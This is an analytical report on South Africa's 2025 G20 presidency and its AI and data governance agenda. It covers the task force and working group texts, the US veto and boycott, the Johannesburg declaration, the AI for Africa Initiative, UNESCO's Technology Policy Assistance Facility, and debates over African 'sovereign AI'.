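# South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency and African priorities on AI

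## How the G20 works and what South Africa set out to do on AI

The G20, or Group of Twenty, is a forum in which the governments of the world's largest economies discuss economic and social policy. A different member chairs it each year. South Africa, the first African country to chair the group, did so from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025 and set up three task forces for the year. One dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) and with data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share, use and profit from data.

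### The members and the presidency

The G20 consists of 19 countries and two regional bodies, the European Union and the African Union. The countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the G20's official site during South Africa's presidency, the members account for around 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's people. South Africa was the only African member until the African Union joined in 2023, during India's presidency.

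The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and heads of government began meeting in 2008, when the financial crisis hit. It still has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Members decide by consensus, which traditionally means that no member in attendance objects (Gu, 2025, *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means*). One government can therefore block a text, and nobody can force a government to do what it agreed to.

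Most members seem content with the G20's informality. South Africa's G20 Presidency surveyed the members for its *G20@20 Review* (2025), a stocktaking that leaders had requested in 2024, and 20 of the 21 responded. Of these, 80% found the level of informality appropriate, but 35% thought the G20 had not been effective at carrying out its past commitments. That is unsurprising, since the G20 has no secretariat to follow up with members.

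The presidency controls the agenda, which it draws up in consultation with the other members. It also convenes the meetings, decides which guest countries and international organisations to invite, and drafts the texts. It recruits knowledge partners, which are international organisations, universities and institutes that write papers and run workshops for it. The previous and next chairs help the presidency, and in 2025 these were Brazil and the United States.

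The G20 divides its work into two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the Finance Track, and the Sherpa Track covers everything else. A sherpa is a leader's personal representative, who spends the year preparing the summit. The sherpas oversee 15 working groups of officials, each on a subject such as health, trade or the digital economy. A group's year often ends with a meeting of the relevant ministers. South Africa planned around 130 meetings in all.

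### Declarations and chair's statements

Ministers' meetings aim to produce a ministerial declaration that every member agrees to. *Building camels, not horses* (2025), by the think tank Research ICT Africa, describes the last round of talks on the digital economy, which the think tank attended as a knowledge partner to the presidency. Delegates went through a draft paragraph by paragraph for four days, adding and striking out words until everyone present could accept the result.

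If a member still refuses, the presidency can issue the text under its own name as a chair's statement, which represents only the host's views even if the wording is identical. The host loses prestige, and future negotiators have a much weaker basis for reusing the text. Research ICT Africa noticed that the negotiators preferred to reuse language from earlier presidencies, so wording that all members have once accepted tends to come back in later years.

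Leaders adopt the third sort of text, the Leaders' Declaration, at the annual summit. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, counted 174 commitments in the 2024 declaration and called them "politically binding". Like G20 decisions generally, they are not legally binding (German Finance Ministry, *G20 Finance Track Documents*), but a government that ignores one may lose some credibility with its peers.

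### What the G20 had already agreed on AI

The G20's main agreement on AI is the G20 AI Principles, which trade and digital economy ministers adopted in Tsukuba in June 2019, during Japan's presidency. The ministers drew them from a recommendation that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted a month earlier. Under the principles, those who develop and use AI should be fair and accountable, make decisions transparently, and respect the rule of law, privacy, equality, diversity and labour rights. G20 leaders welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles" at the Osaka summit. *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by CAIDP, a research organisation that follows AI policy, reproduces the main texts.

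In the 2025 survey, South Africa's G20 Presidency found that 75% of members regarded the non-binding principles as a milestone, and two said the principles had influenced their national policy. But the principles mainly address the conduct of people who already build or use AI, while South Africa was worried about who gets to build it.

### Why AI got a second body

Before 2025, most G20 discussion of AI took place in the Digital Economy Working Group, which started as a task force under China's presidency in 2016 and became permanent under Italy's in 2021. South Africa kept AI on that group's agenda and created a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development alongside it.

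The official reason for the task force, given in the *G20 South Africa Presidency Concept Note and Calendar*, was that it could bring together the AI and data questions that also come up in the groups on employment, education, agriculture, trade, culture and research, and in the Finance Track. At the task force's third meeting, deputy communications minister Mondli Gungubele described its duty as "to coordinate, track, and advise. Not to centralize control" (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*). It would map where AI mattered across the G20 and keep the language on AI consistent across the groups' texts.

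The second reason for creating a task force was more political. In *South Africa's G20 Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), a paper for the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, the South African Government argued that Africa and other developing countries would fall further behind unless they gained more capacity and investment. A task force with its own name and projects could attract support for that, while one of four agenda items in a working group probably could not.

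The working group, meanwhile, had these priorities, which South Africa's G20 Presidency set out in *Digital Economy Working Group*, its issue note for the members:

1. Connectivity for inclusive digital development.
2. Digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments on which public and private services run.
3. Digital innovation ecosystems for micro, small and medium enterprises.
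4. Equitable, inclusive and just AI.

Under the last of these, the group planned a workshop on AI and inequality, a toolkit for reducing the inequalities that AI can cause, guidelines for giving small firms and researchers access to data, and a workshop on deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound). It also meant to identify the key elements of AI strategies and regulation that could help countries respond to the technology.

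The working group was meant to produce tools for digital ministries, while the task force would monitor AI across the whole G20 and run the projects for Africa. In practice, the two roles were hard to separate. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies ran both bodies, and its minister, Solly Malatsi, opened their April sessions with a single speech (*Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group and Task Force*). The working group's plan to help countries with AI policy was also very similar to the AI policy advice facility that the task force promised.

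Other members doubted that task forces were a good format. Only 30% of respondents to the 2025 survey considered temporary task forces effective, and some recommended placing each one under the most relevant working group, so that the right ministers would endorse its results and work would not be duplicated. These comments were about task forces in general, but they apply fairly well to the one on AI.

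Both bodies planned four meetings, mostly back to back in the same place. The dates shifted a little. CAIDP records the task force's first meeting on 25 and 26 February, almost two weeks later than planned. *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (SAnews, 2025) and *Minister Malatsi Sets Bold Digital Agenda at G20 Working Group Meeting* (Onyeagoro, 2025) place the April and June openings a day earlier than planned. In the table, "planned" marks a date from the presidency's original calendar.

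| 2025 | Digital Economy Working Group | AI Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| February | First meeting, online (planned 11–13) | First meeting, online, 25–26 |
| April | Second meeting, Gqeberha, from 7 April | Second meeting, Gqeberha (planned 11–12) |
| June | Third meeting, Limpopo, from 9 June | Third meeting, Limpopo (planned 13–14) |
| September | Fourth meeting, Cape Town, 22–25; ministers, 29 | Fourth meeting, Cape Town (planned 17–19); ministers, 30 |

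### The diagnosis

South Africa's G20 Presidency listed in the concept note what keeps developing countries from being ready for AI. They have unequal access to digital infrastructure, too few skilled people and weak research institutions, and many lack the laws and regulators to govern data and AI. A few companies also dominate the market for AI and digital technology, and jobs are at risk.

In its sharpest passage, the presidency warned that even where people in the global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) have internet access, their countries risk supplying data and cheap, unskilled digital labour to the rest of the world while importing the finished products. Developing countries have long made a similar complaint about exporting ore and importing machinery. The presidency gave no figures to support its warning, so it shouldn't be read as a finding.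 The concern does explain why the task force's title includes data governance as well as AI. The presidency wanted to move from what it called an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" to community control and a fairer division of the value that data creates.

It did put the number of people without internet access at 2.9 billion, about a third of humanity. This is an ITU estimate from 2021. Malatsi repeated it in April 2025, but the ministers' text of September 2025 gives 2.6 billion, so the older figure overstates the gap by about 300 million.

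Why people are offline matters more than the correction. Malatsi told delegates that most people who are offline already live within range of a mobile broadband network but don't use it because of the price of data or phones, or because they lack the skills. In the issue note for the working group, South Africa's G20 Presidency made the same point about countries where broadband covers more than 90% of the population but fewer than 20% use the internet. If that is right, building more infrastructure will not by itself do much for these people. AI development does need more infrastructure, because it requires data centres and computing power that much of the continent doesn't have.

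### The African Union's strategy

South Africa could draw on an existing programme for the continent, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted at its session of 18–19 July 2024 in Accra, Ghana. The strategy aims to harness AI's benefits, address its risks, build capabilities, foster cooperation within Africa and beyond, and stimulate investment. Fifteen action areas follow from these five aims, including regulation, public services, start-ups, skills and technical standards. Two of them are directly relevant to a G20 presidency because they call for a larger African role in global AI governance and for partnerships that would bring in money and technical help.

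The gaps that the African Union identified are mostly physical. Africa is short of the reliable electricity, broadband, data centres and computing power that AI needs. It also lacks large, high-quality datasets and enough trained people. Developers elsewhere tend to train their systems on data from rich countries, which can build in biases against African users. Still, the strategy cites a count of more than 2,400 organisations working on AI innovation in Africa, 41% of them start-ups.

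The strategy is weaker on the size of AI's potential economic benefits. It cites an estimate that AI could contribute $1.5 trillion, which it equates with 6% of Africa's output. The two figures cannot both be right, because together they imply an African economy of $25 trillion, several times its real size. Elsewhere in the document, the African Union concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

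The bigger difficulty was carrying out the strategy, which instructed the African Union Commission, the Union's executive, to write a five-year implementation plan and find ways to pay for it. When South Africa took the G20 chair less than five months later, the continent had agreed on its goals but still needed the means to achieve them.

### What South Africa promised

The task force's deliverables, as South Africa's G20 Presidency set them out in the concept note, were these:

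1. An "AI for Africa" initiative to accelerate the African Union's strategy. It would address gaps in talent, employment, digital and computer infrastructure, ethical policy implementation and capacity building. G20 members and companies would support it with voluntary and in-kind commitments, and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the ITU, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank would back it.
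2. A Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which would help G20 members, and countries of the global South more widely, to draw up national strategies, policies and laws.
3. Two high-level workshops. One, a Data Governance Dialogue, would bring out where members' views on data already converged. The other would demonstrate ethical uses of AI for sustainable development and lead to a report on best practices.
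4. A high-level statement on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. In it the G20 would commit itself to develop and spread AI technologies that are ethical, sustainable, accessible, sparing with resources and friendly to the environment.

The list gives no funding amount, number of countries to help or date beyond the presidency's year, so some of these promises are easy to keep formally. Launching an initiative is much easier than closing a gap in computing power. No item deals directly with market concentration, although the presidency had named it among the main barriers. By the first task force meeting in February, CAIDP reports, South Africa had added proposals for a third workshop, on AI in science, and an AI for Africa conference.

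The items also differed in whose consent they needed. A presidency can hold workshops on its own and launch an initiative or a facility with any willing partners, but a text that commits the G20 needs every member's consent. In the concept note, the presidency called the planned text a "statement" in one sentence and a "declaration" in the next, although the two are not interchangeable. On 30 September 2025, the task force's ministerial meeting produced a chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025).

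## What the AI and data governance texts say, and who agreed to them

The task force's statement was the second chair's statement from Cape Town in two days. The digital economy ministers had ended their meeting with the first on 29 September 2025. South Africa had wanted a ministerial declaration, and for a few days it seemed to have one.

### The US veto

Officials of the Digital Economy Working Group met from 22 to 25 September to finish the draft. The United States did not attend in person, according to Research ICT Africa. In a virtual statement at the start, it objected to substantial portions of the draft, said it saw little value in negotiating line by line, and recommended that South Africa issue the text as a chair's statement. The other delegations went ahead with the negotiations, and everyone present accepted the final text.

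At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the US representative rejected the text, so South Africa issued a chair's statement instead, as the United States had recommended a week earlier.

Before the veto, South Africa had made concessions to reach a consensus, and delegates had diluted much of the first draft's stronger language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the global South. The consensus failed, and Research ICT Africa adds that there was no opportunity to restore the language after the veto.

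Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) also criticises the final text for not formalising "rights-centric AI governance" or data justice. This is only half right, because human rights come up throughout the text, though mostly as existing obligations that AI policy should respect. But justice was dropped when the group's fourth priority changed from "equitable, inclusive and just" AI at the start of the year to "Equitable, Inclusive, Trustworthy and Sustainable" AI in the final text.

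### Did the task force's text fail for the same reason?

This is probably true, but the evidence is thinner. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) blames "key G20 Member States", in the plural, for the failure to agree, but doesn't name them. The South African foreign ministry's list of the year's results, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025), gives no reason for the failure.

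South Africa attached the working group's statement to the task force's statement as its first annex. This is the best evidence that governments accepted the working group's statement, because a government that had rejected it on Monday would have been unlikely to endorse a document containing it on Tuesday.

The United States may not have been the only member that did not agree to the AI texts. The foreign ministry said that the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not associate themselves with the energy ministers' text, but it gave no such list for AI. Across all ministerial meetings, it counted nine with negotiated outcomes and twelve with chair's statements, so the AI texts were not unusual.

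It is also unclear what the United States disliked about these texts. Its public objections concern South Africa's presidency as a whole. *G20 summit adopts declaration despite US boycott*, by Cocks, Payne and colleagues, reports that President Donald Trump rejected the presidency's agenda of solidarity and of helping developing countries with disasters, clean energy and debt. None of the US objections it quotes mentions AI.

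The Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, may have been a sticking point. The working group's text invokes them in its first paragraph, and *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that references to the goals met resistance in the leaders' negotiations. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues work at the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that sat in on those talks as a partner to the sherpa team. They don't say that the same thing happened in Cape Town, so it is a guess that the goals were disputed there too.

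### Data governance

In the G20 task force's statement, the presidency called data governance an imperative for responsible and equitable AI. It listed three pieces of work on the subject:

- A high-level workshop on data governance and AI.
- A paper on data governance priorities for equitable and sustainable AI, by the African Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa.
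- A toolkit by UNESCO, which covers newer problems such as synthetic data (data that a computer generates) and AI agents, and the role of the regulators who oversee data protection and access to information.

The meeting "noted" all three. In diplomatic language, noting a paper means acknowledging that it exists, while welcoming it would express some approval.

The presidency's summary of the workshop describes data governance as key to "consent and compensation for rights holders". It also encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, including where they "extract data value", so that a company that profits from a country's data would help that country build its own AI. It suggests public-private partnerships as a way to pay for shared pools of data, with priority for local languages. This is the closest that the summary or the main text comes to a remedy for the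 problem South Africa started from, but it creates no duty to contribute and sets no amount.

In its work on data, the working group focused on those who lack it. A start-up or university may be unable to train an AI system because governments and large companies hold the data it needs. South Africa's G20 Presidency therefore wrote guidelines on access to data for researchers and for small firms that use AI. In the chair's statement, it proposed that governments set up data pools, and it encouraged companies to share datasets for disaster response and other public purposes while protecting personal data.

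Both texts also refer to "data free flow with trust", Japan's 2019 formula for letting data cross borders subject to privacy, security and intellectual property protections. The working group's statement affirms it twice, once for digital public infrastructure and once for AI. In the task force's statement, it appears only in the annex, as a point raised in discussion.

### Languages, inequality and deepfakes

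Language models learn from text, so they tend to work badly in languages with little digitised material. In the task force's statement, the presidency called high-quality datasets in indigenous and local languages "essential". But collecting such material can mean taking a community's stories and knowledge without asking. The statement therefore calls for "fair remuneration" and respect for traditional knowledge, local ownership, privacy and intellectual property.

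Who would pay whom, and how much, remains open. The same sentence also lists "the need for innovation", which a developer could easily cite as a reason not to pay.

The main product on inequality was a toolkit that UNESCO prepared for the presidency to help governments consider the unequal effects of AI systems, from design to use. A virtual workshop on the subject took place on 4 and 5 June. The working group's statement also contains a commitment to address algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that disadvantage some groups, and to foster tools for auditing how AI systems perform in the real world. This commitment is worded more strongly than much of the text, but after the veto it applied to South Africa at most.

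The passages on deepfakes describe the dangers in more detail than the response to them. The dangers listed are non-consensual explicit material, fraud, identity theft and the manipulation of public opinion. Members who attended a workshop considered better ways to detect false content and "reflected" on how AI services and social media platforms could watermark and label it. The working group's statement says "the G20 members" attended this workshop, while the task force's statement, dated a day later, says "some G20 members" did.

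### What South Africa lost and kept

The concept note of late 2024 was a good deal blunter than the Cape Town texts. Its main complaints and aims fared as follows:

| Concept note | Cape Town texts |
|---|---|
| An "exploitative model of data ownership" should give way to community control | Local ownership, consent, compensation and fair remuneration, without the word "exploitative" |
| A few companies dominate AI | No mention of dominance; a level playing field for small firms and researchers |
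| Jobs are at risk | No mention of jobs lost to AI |
| AI should spare resources and the environment | Encouragement for efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact |
| Developing countries lack computing power, data and skills | Cooperation on all three, with technology transfer on voluntary terms |

South Africa kept several of the proposed remedies in the two texts but lost most of the explanation of why they were needed. Calls for fair remuneration and a level playing field make more sense if someone is paying too little or has an unfair advantage, but neither text identifies who that might be. This omission probably made the remedies easier to agree to, but it will also make them easier to ignore.

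The task force's statement adds a right to regulate, affirming that each jurisdiction may develop AI and make its own rules for it, within the limits of international law. Governments could cite this right for opposite purposes, such as an African government to justify making foreign companies pay for local data, or another government to avoid regulating its own AI companies.

This right is in some tension with data free flow with trust. A country that requires companies to keep data at home is regulating, but it is also stopping data from flowing. The texts call for data to flow freely and for domestic law to be respected, but they don't say what should happen when the two conflict.

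Readers could find support for their own priorities in the texts. *Result of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in South Africa*, from Japan's Digital Agency, highlights data free flow with trust and interoperability, which the Japanese delegation had argued for in the meeting. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, instead welcomed the emphasis on data governance and the right to regulate. It also wanted the UN to keep a central role in governing AI.

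The South Centre's statement may also show last-minute changes. It praised the chair's text for recognising "equal participation" of all nations, but the published version has "meaningful participation". It also praised a passage on data inequalities that "perpetuate invisibility and discrimination", which is missing from the published task force statement. In a summary of its position, the South Centre (2025) connected the right to regulate with "fair remuneration for data contributions". The published text mentions the two separately and refers to remuneration only for language datasets.

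The simplest explanation is that the South Centre was working from an earlier draft. If so, the task force's text lost some of its stronger language very late, and the right to regulate may once have explicitly included a right to make companies pay for data. Loose paraphrase could explain some of the differences, but it is a less likely explanation for the missing passage.

### The Johannesburg declaration

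The leaders' text of 22 November 2025 is much more general. In it, the G20 (2025) welcomed the task force's work, reaffirmed the 2019 AI Principles, and undertook to promote cooperation to "equitably share" AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. Leaders wanted to hear from both developed and developing countries and recognised the UN's role "alongside other relevant existing fora". They wrote that many issues "must be addressed" for AI to be safe and trustworthy, including human rights, transparency, fairness, human oversight, bias and privacy, but did not specify how or by whom.

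Data governance comes last in that list. The data access guidelines, the payment for data, the local-language datasets and data free flow with trust are missing. Two more paragraphs cover the AI for Africa Initiative and the Technology Policy Assistance Facility.

Trump had announced that no US officials would attend the summit, citing widely discredited allegations that South Africa persecutes its white minority. The sherpas negotiated without the United States, and Ramburuth and colleagues report 23 additional hours of talks near the end. The sherpas had a draft on Friday, 21 November, but Argentina quit the negotiations just before they adopted it.

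Leaders adopted the declaration the next day at the start of the summit, whereas earlier summits had released theirs at the end (Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina only attendee to reject G20 declaration, citing Palestine, geopolitics*). The declaration opens with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", wording that Ramburuth and colleagues describe as a way around the US absence.

The White House accused South Africa of having "weaponised" its presidency, and a senior US official called it shameful to depart from the tradition of issuing only what all members agree to. The Argentine foreign ministry's *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025) also criticised the breach of consensus and described the declaration's treatment of the Middle East conflict as one-sided. The statement did not mention AI.

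South African officials describe Argentina's position differently. Foreign ministry spokesperson Chrispin Phiri told Molefe, in *Argentina raised objections to G20 Leaders' Declaration, but did sign final text*, that Argentina had voiced objections but signed. Yet government spokesperson William Baloyi told Molefe that all the countries present except one had endorsed the declaration. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, attributes the declaration to all 20 members other than the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Argentina's own statement. The safest count is that 19 of the 21 members endorsed it, all except the United States and Argentina.

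Whether the text was adopted by consensus depends on how consensus is defined. If it means that no member in attendance objects, the US absence matters little. Argentina's position is harder to reconcile with that definition, because it attended and said that it could not endorse the text. South Africa's sherpa, Zane Dangor, argued that the boycott was unprecedented and had forced members to revisit how an informal body defines consensus. Phiri said that Argentina had also raised objections in Brazil the year before, and that this had not prevented adoption there either.

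The boycott may have helped South Africa, because no US representative was in Johannesburg to block the text, as one had done at the ministers' meeting in Cape Town.

### What the endorsement is worth

South Africa presented both outcomes as successes. In his *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi spoke to the digital ministers of the frameworks "we have agreed upon" and said the group had shown multilateral cooperation to be "not only possible, but powerful". He didn't mention the US objection. Dangor insisted that the Johannesburg declaration stands as much as Brazil's does. President Cyril Ramaphosa saw in it a "renewed commitment to multilateral cooperation" (allAfrica's *G20 Summit Ends With Commitment to Multilateralism, Despite U.S. Boycott*).

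Some outside observers were also optimistic. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that other countries will write the rules if the United States stays away, and that the summit established AI as a public good that countries must govern collectively. The first point is plausible, but the second overstates what leaders agreed to. The declaration does not describe AI this way, and the working group's statement uses "public good" to describe open data.

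The critics mostly object to the content. Ramburuth and colleagues call the AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak" and regret that it dropped earlier language on the digital divide and on including workers. (Another part of the declaration does reaffirm leaders' commitment to bridging digital divides.) They also quote Danny Bradlow, a professor who considers the declaration an "extreme example" of a text without commitments anyone could hold states to. PISM's *The G20 Summit in South Africa* (2025), from a Polish foreign policy institute, likewise finds no specific decisions and concludes that the G20 is seriously weaker.

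These criticisms would apply even if the United States had signed. Ramburuth and colleagues counted 27 uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration, up from 8 the year before. Because the text is voluntary, a US signature would not have obliged American companies to share data or label deepfakes.

US endorsement would still have had some value. Research ICT Africa points out that a handful of corporations in only two countries drive AI development. China, the other leading AI power, endorsed the declaration. But where South Africa's plans depend on large American companies, such as for contributions to local datasets, their government's political support would have helped. The US position matters much less for UNESCO's toolkits and the guidelines on data access, because any government can use them without permission.

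The lack of agreement also limits what South Africa's successors can build on. The Johannesburg declaration gives negotiators some accepted wording to reuse, but most of it covers general principles that the G20 had accepted before. The more original ideas, such as fair remuneration for language data, appear only in the chair's statements from Cape Town. The United States, which held the next presidency, dropped almost all of South Africa's Africa-focused agenda, according to allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026).

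## The AI for Africa Initiative and the Technology Policy Assistance Facility

South Africa launched both schemes it had promised for Africa. The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The Technology Policy Assistance Facility is a UNESCO service meant to help governments write AI policy. A year later, there seems to be no published account of a country that the facility has helped. A small British contribution from the week of the launch seems to be the only donor money tied to the initiative by name.

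### How the initiative is supposed to work

South Africa proposed the initiative in its concept note and then developed it with the African Union, according to the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the task force's ministerial meeting. They presented it at the AI for Africa Conference in Cape Town on 30 September and 1 October 2025, which South Africa hosted with UNESCO's support. In June, Gungubele had promised the conference would showcase AI projects from all 54 African countries.

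The G20 texts give no office, director or contact point for the initiative. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* describes it as a platform that participants can join to share capacity, computing power and curated datasets, but it is unclear how anyone joins. For example, a university in Malawi that needs computing time would presumably have to find a donor by itself.

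Funding is also voluntary. The G20 encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" without specifying who should give what. In its statement to the conference, the South Centre mentioned an "AI for Africa Fund" as one financing mechanism being explored. There is no sign that such a fund has opened since.

South Africa set up a firmer arrangement in the Finance Track. Ndzana Olomo (2026), in *G20 Africa Engagement Framework (AEF) & AU G20 Continental Steering Mechanism*, describes a programme on debt, infrastructure and the cost of capital that runs until 2030. South Africa coordinates it and has two posts at its National Treasury for this work. It must report to G20 ministers every year, review progress in 2028 and write a final report in 2030. Finance and central bank deputies endorsed the plan unanimously on 8 October 2025, about a week after the Cape Town AI meeting.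 Neither the framework nor the AI for Africa Initiative creates new bodies, but only the framework requires annual reporting.

### How the wording changed

| | Concept note, late 2024 | Cape Town, 30 September 2025 | Johannesburg, 22 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initiative | Would "accelerate" the AU Continental AI Strategy | "acknowledged" | "welcome the launch" |
| Computing power | One of the gaps to address | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
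| Resources | Voluntary and in-kind commitments | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions |
| The facility | Would help with strategies, policies and laws | "welcomed" | "note" |

Leaders expressed stronger support for the initiative than the Cape Town text did, but weaker support for the facility and for access to computing power. On computing power, the Cape Town text made a vague promise, "we will promote access", whereas the leaders wrote "we encourage the promotion of access" without saying who should promote it.

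The Cape Town promise had much weaker backing than the leaders' wording, which 19 members endorsed. The promise comes from a chair's statement, so the "we" in it refers to South Africa at most. The G20 as a whole therefore never promised Africa computing power. Perhaps the governments that had to endorse the leaders' text didn't want a duty to provide computing power, but that is a guess.

The Cape Town text and the AI section of the leaders' declaration no longer mention the African Union's strategy, which has fifteen action areas against which anyone could check progress. The Cape Town text does mention Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, but the leaders' AI section does not. The initiative now has four "building blocks": computing power, talent and training, datasets, and infrastructure. These do not include employment or ethical policy, two of the gaps listed in the concept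 note.

Neither text specifies an amount of funding, a deadline or a secretariat. The G20 could be more specific when a programme already existed. In the energy section of the same declaration, leaders welcomed Mission 300, a World Bank and African Development Bank plan to connect 300 million people in Africa to electricity by 2030.

### The four gaps in figures

Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chair of the African Union Commission, told an Ethiopian forum that Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. For comparison, Ndzana Olomo expects the continent to have a quarter of the world's people by 2050.

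The infrastructure gap begins with electricity, which more than 600 million Africans lack, according to the G20 leaders. Internet access is also very uneven within countries. UNESCO (2025) found that 17% of rural Kenyans were connected, compared with 44% of urban Kenyans, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

National figures on talent are easier to find than continental ones. UNESCO reports that 15% of South Africans had basic digital skills, against a global average of roughly 44%. For advanced skills, the figures were 5% and 7.5%. These are general computing skills, so the figures don't measure how many people can build an AI system. They suggest that South Africa is further behind the global average in people who can use the technology than in specialists.

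There is no good figure for Africa's share of AI training data either, but the effects of missing data are visible. UNESCO found that farming and environmental tools in Senegal trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in rural areas and in local languages. Missing data can also make AI less safe. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found users can get around a system's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digitised text.

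Closing any of these gaps takes money. BMZ Digital.Global's *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025), a German development ministry page, puts Africa's share of projected worldwide AI investment at 0.3% and its share of the AI market at 2.5%. It also projects that AI could add as much as $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, which is hard to believe because that is roughly the continent's current annual output.

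### What "sovereign AI" could mean

In both texts, the G20 encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" without defining them. In her *Keynote Statement* to the Cape Town conference, Haddadi described digital sovereignty as "agency", by which she meant investing in computing power, building data systems that work across borders, protecting African data and turning knowledge into African-owned intellectual property. She added that sovereignty does not mean isolation and that Africa should enter partnerships "from a position of strength".

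This could cover several things at very different prices. One of the cheaper ones is a set of test questions, written with native speakers, that a government can use to check how well a foreign AI system works in the country's languages. A government can also choose where its public services run. Sabin (2026) reports in *UN agency and DFINITY launch sovereign AI pilots for governments* that, in August 2026, a UN agency and the Swiss-based organisation DFINITY announced pilots of an alternative to the big cloud companies.

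At a forum in Cape Town co-hosted by South Africa's communications department, ministers and officials from Malawi, Kenya, Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda committed to developing shared AI infrastructure. IT-Online reports that Hover Gao, who heads the Chinese technology company Huawei in sub-Saharan Africa, urged countries to build national or regional AI computing centres and to develop large general-purpose models trained on African data.

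The main argument for sovereignty is that renting everything from abroad leaves a country with little bargaining power. The South Centre pointed out that a few actors control most of the world's data and computing power, and warned that African countries could end up without digital industries of their own. A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a service. Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, said at the Cape Town forum that domestic computing also keeps sensitive information inside the country.

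Critics can reply that most African governments cannot afford AI computing centres. Ndzana Olomo puts Africa's infrastructure gap at $100 billion a year, not counting AI chips. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a computing centre is a recurring expense. Sharing centres between countries lowers the cost for each, but governments have to agree on where to put them and who gets to use them first.

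A second objection is that building AI facilities at home can deepen the dependence on foreign suppliers that it is meant to reduce. UN Global Compact's *Unstoppable Africa 2025* (2025) describes AI facilities, due by the end of 2026, that will run on chips from the American company Nvidia. A country that buys a Huawei data centre to avoid American cloud companies still depends on a foreign supplier.

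Even the African Union's use of "sovereign" is open to this objection. In February 2026, the African Union (2026) announced an agreement with Google to build "Africa's sovereign digital capacity". Google offered free access to its AI tools, some in local languages such as Amharic, and plans to train three million students and teachers by 2030. This help is useful, but people who learn on Google's tools may well become its customers.

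The objection about suppliers seems right for hardware. It is much weaker for datasets, language tests and trained people, because a country keeps those when it changes supplier, provided the people don't emigrate. The UN panel's findings support starting with data, tests and training. According to UNIN, the panel concluded that developing the most advanced models is not the only route to AI capacity, and that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggests pooling some of the work through a global hub for technical assistance and better-connected collections of open-source AI. On this view, African countries could afford the "Africa-centric" part of the G20's phrase much more easily than the "sovereign" part.

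### What the facility offers

UNESCO set up the Technology Policy Assistance Facility under South Africa's presidency. Gungubele called it "a knowledge-sharing and support mechanism" that would help governments, particularly in the global South, keep up with AI policy, ethics and regulation. In Cape Town, the presidency wrote that the facility could help countries shape AI policies that respect human rights. Leaders left human rights out of their sentence on the facility and wrote that it would draw on "global experiences and research". Neither text mentions help with drafting laws, which had been part of the original plan.

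The G20 texts don't name a funder or explain how a government should apply. Presumably a ministry would approach UNESCO, as many had done before the facility existed. By the time of the Cape Town conference, UNESCO had worked with 77 countries, 29 of them in Africa, on putting its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into national policy, according to Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa* (2025). It had also helped the African Union develop its continental strategy.

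UNESCO's main tool for this work is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which over 70 countries are using. The assessment covers a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO and the government also consult AI experts and other interested groups about their priorities and concerns. UNESCO then recommends policies to fill the gaps it finds.

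There is no known case from the facility itself, so this example comes from an earlier assessment in Chile. UNESCO found that Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and governance, so agencies could not share information quickly and securely. One result was that Chile had no policies on AI and the environment. Officials also lacked information on how AI affects children, women and sexual minorities. UNESCO concludes that governments need common rules for sharing data across ministries, with ethical safeguards built in. Helping a government write such rules is the kind of work South Africa intended the facility to do.

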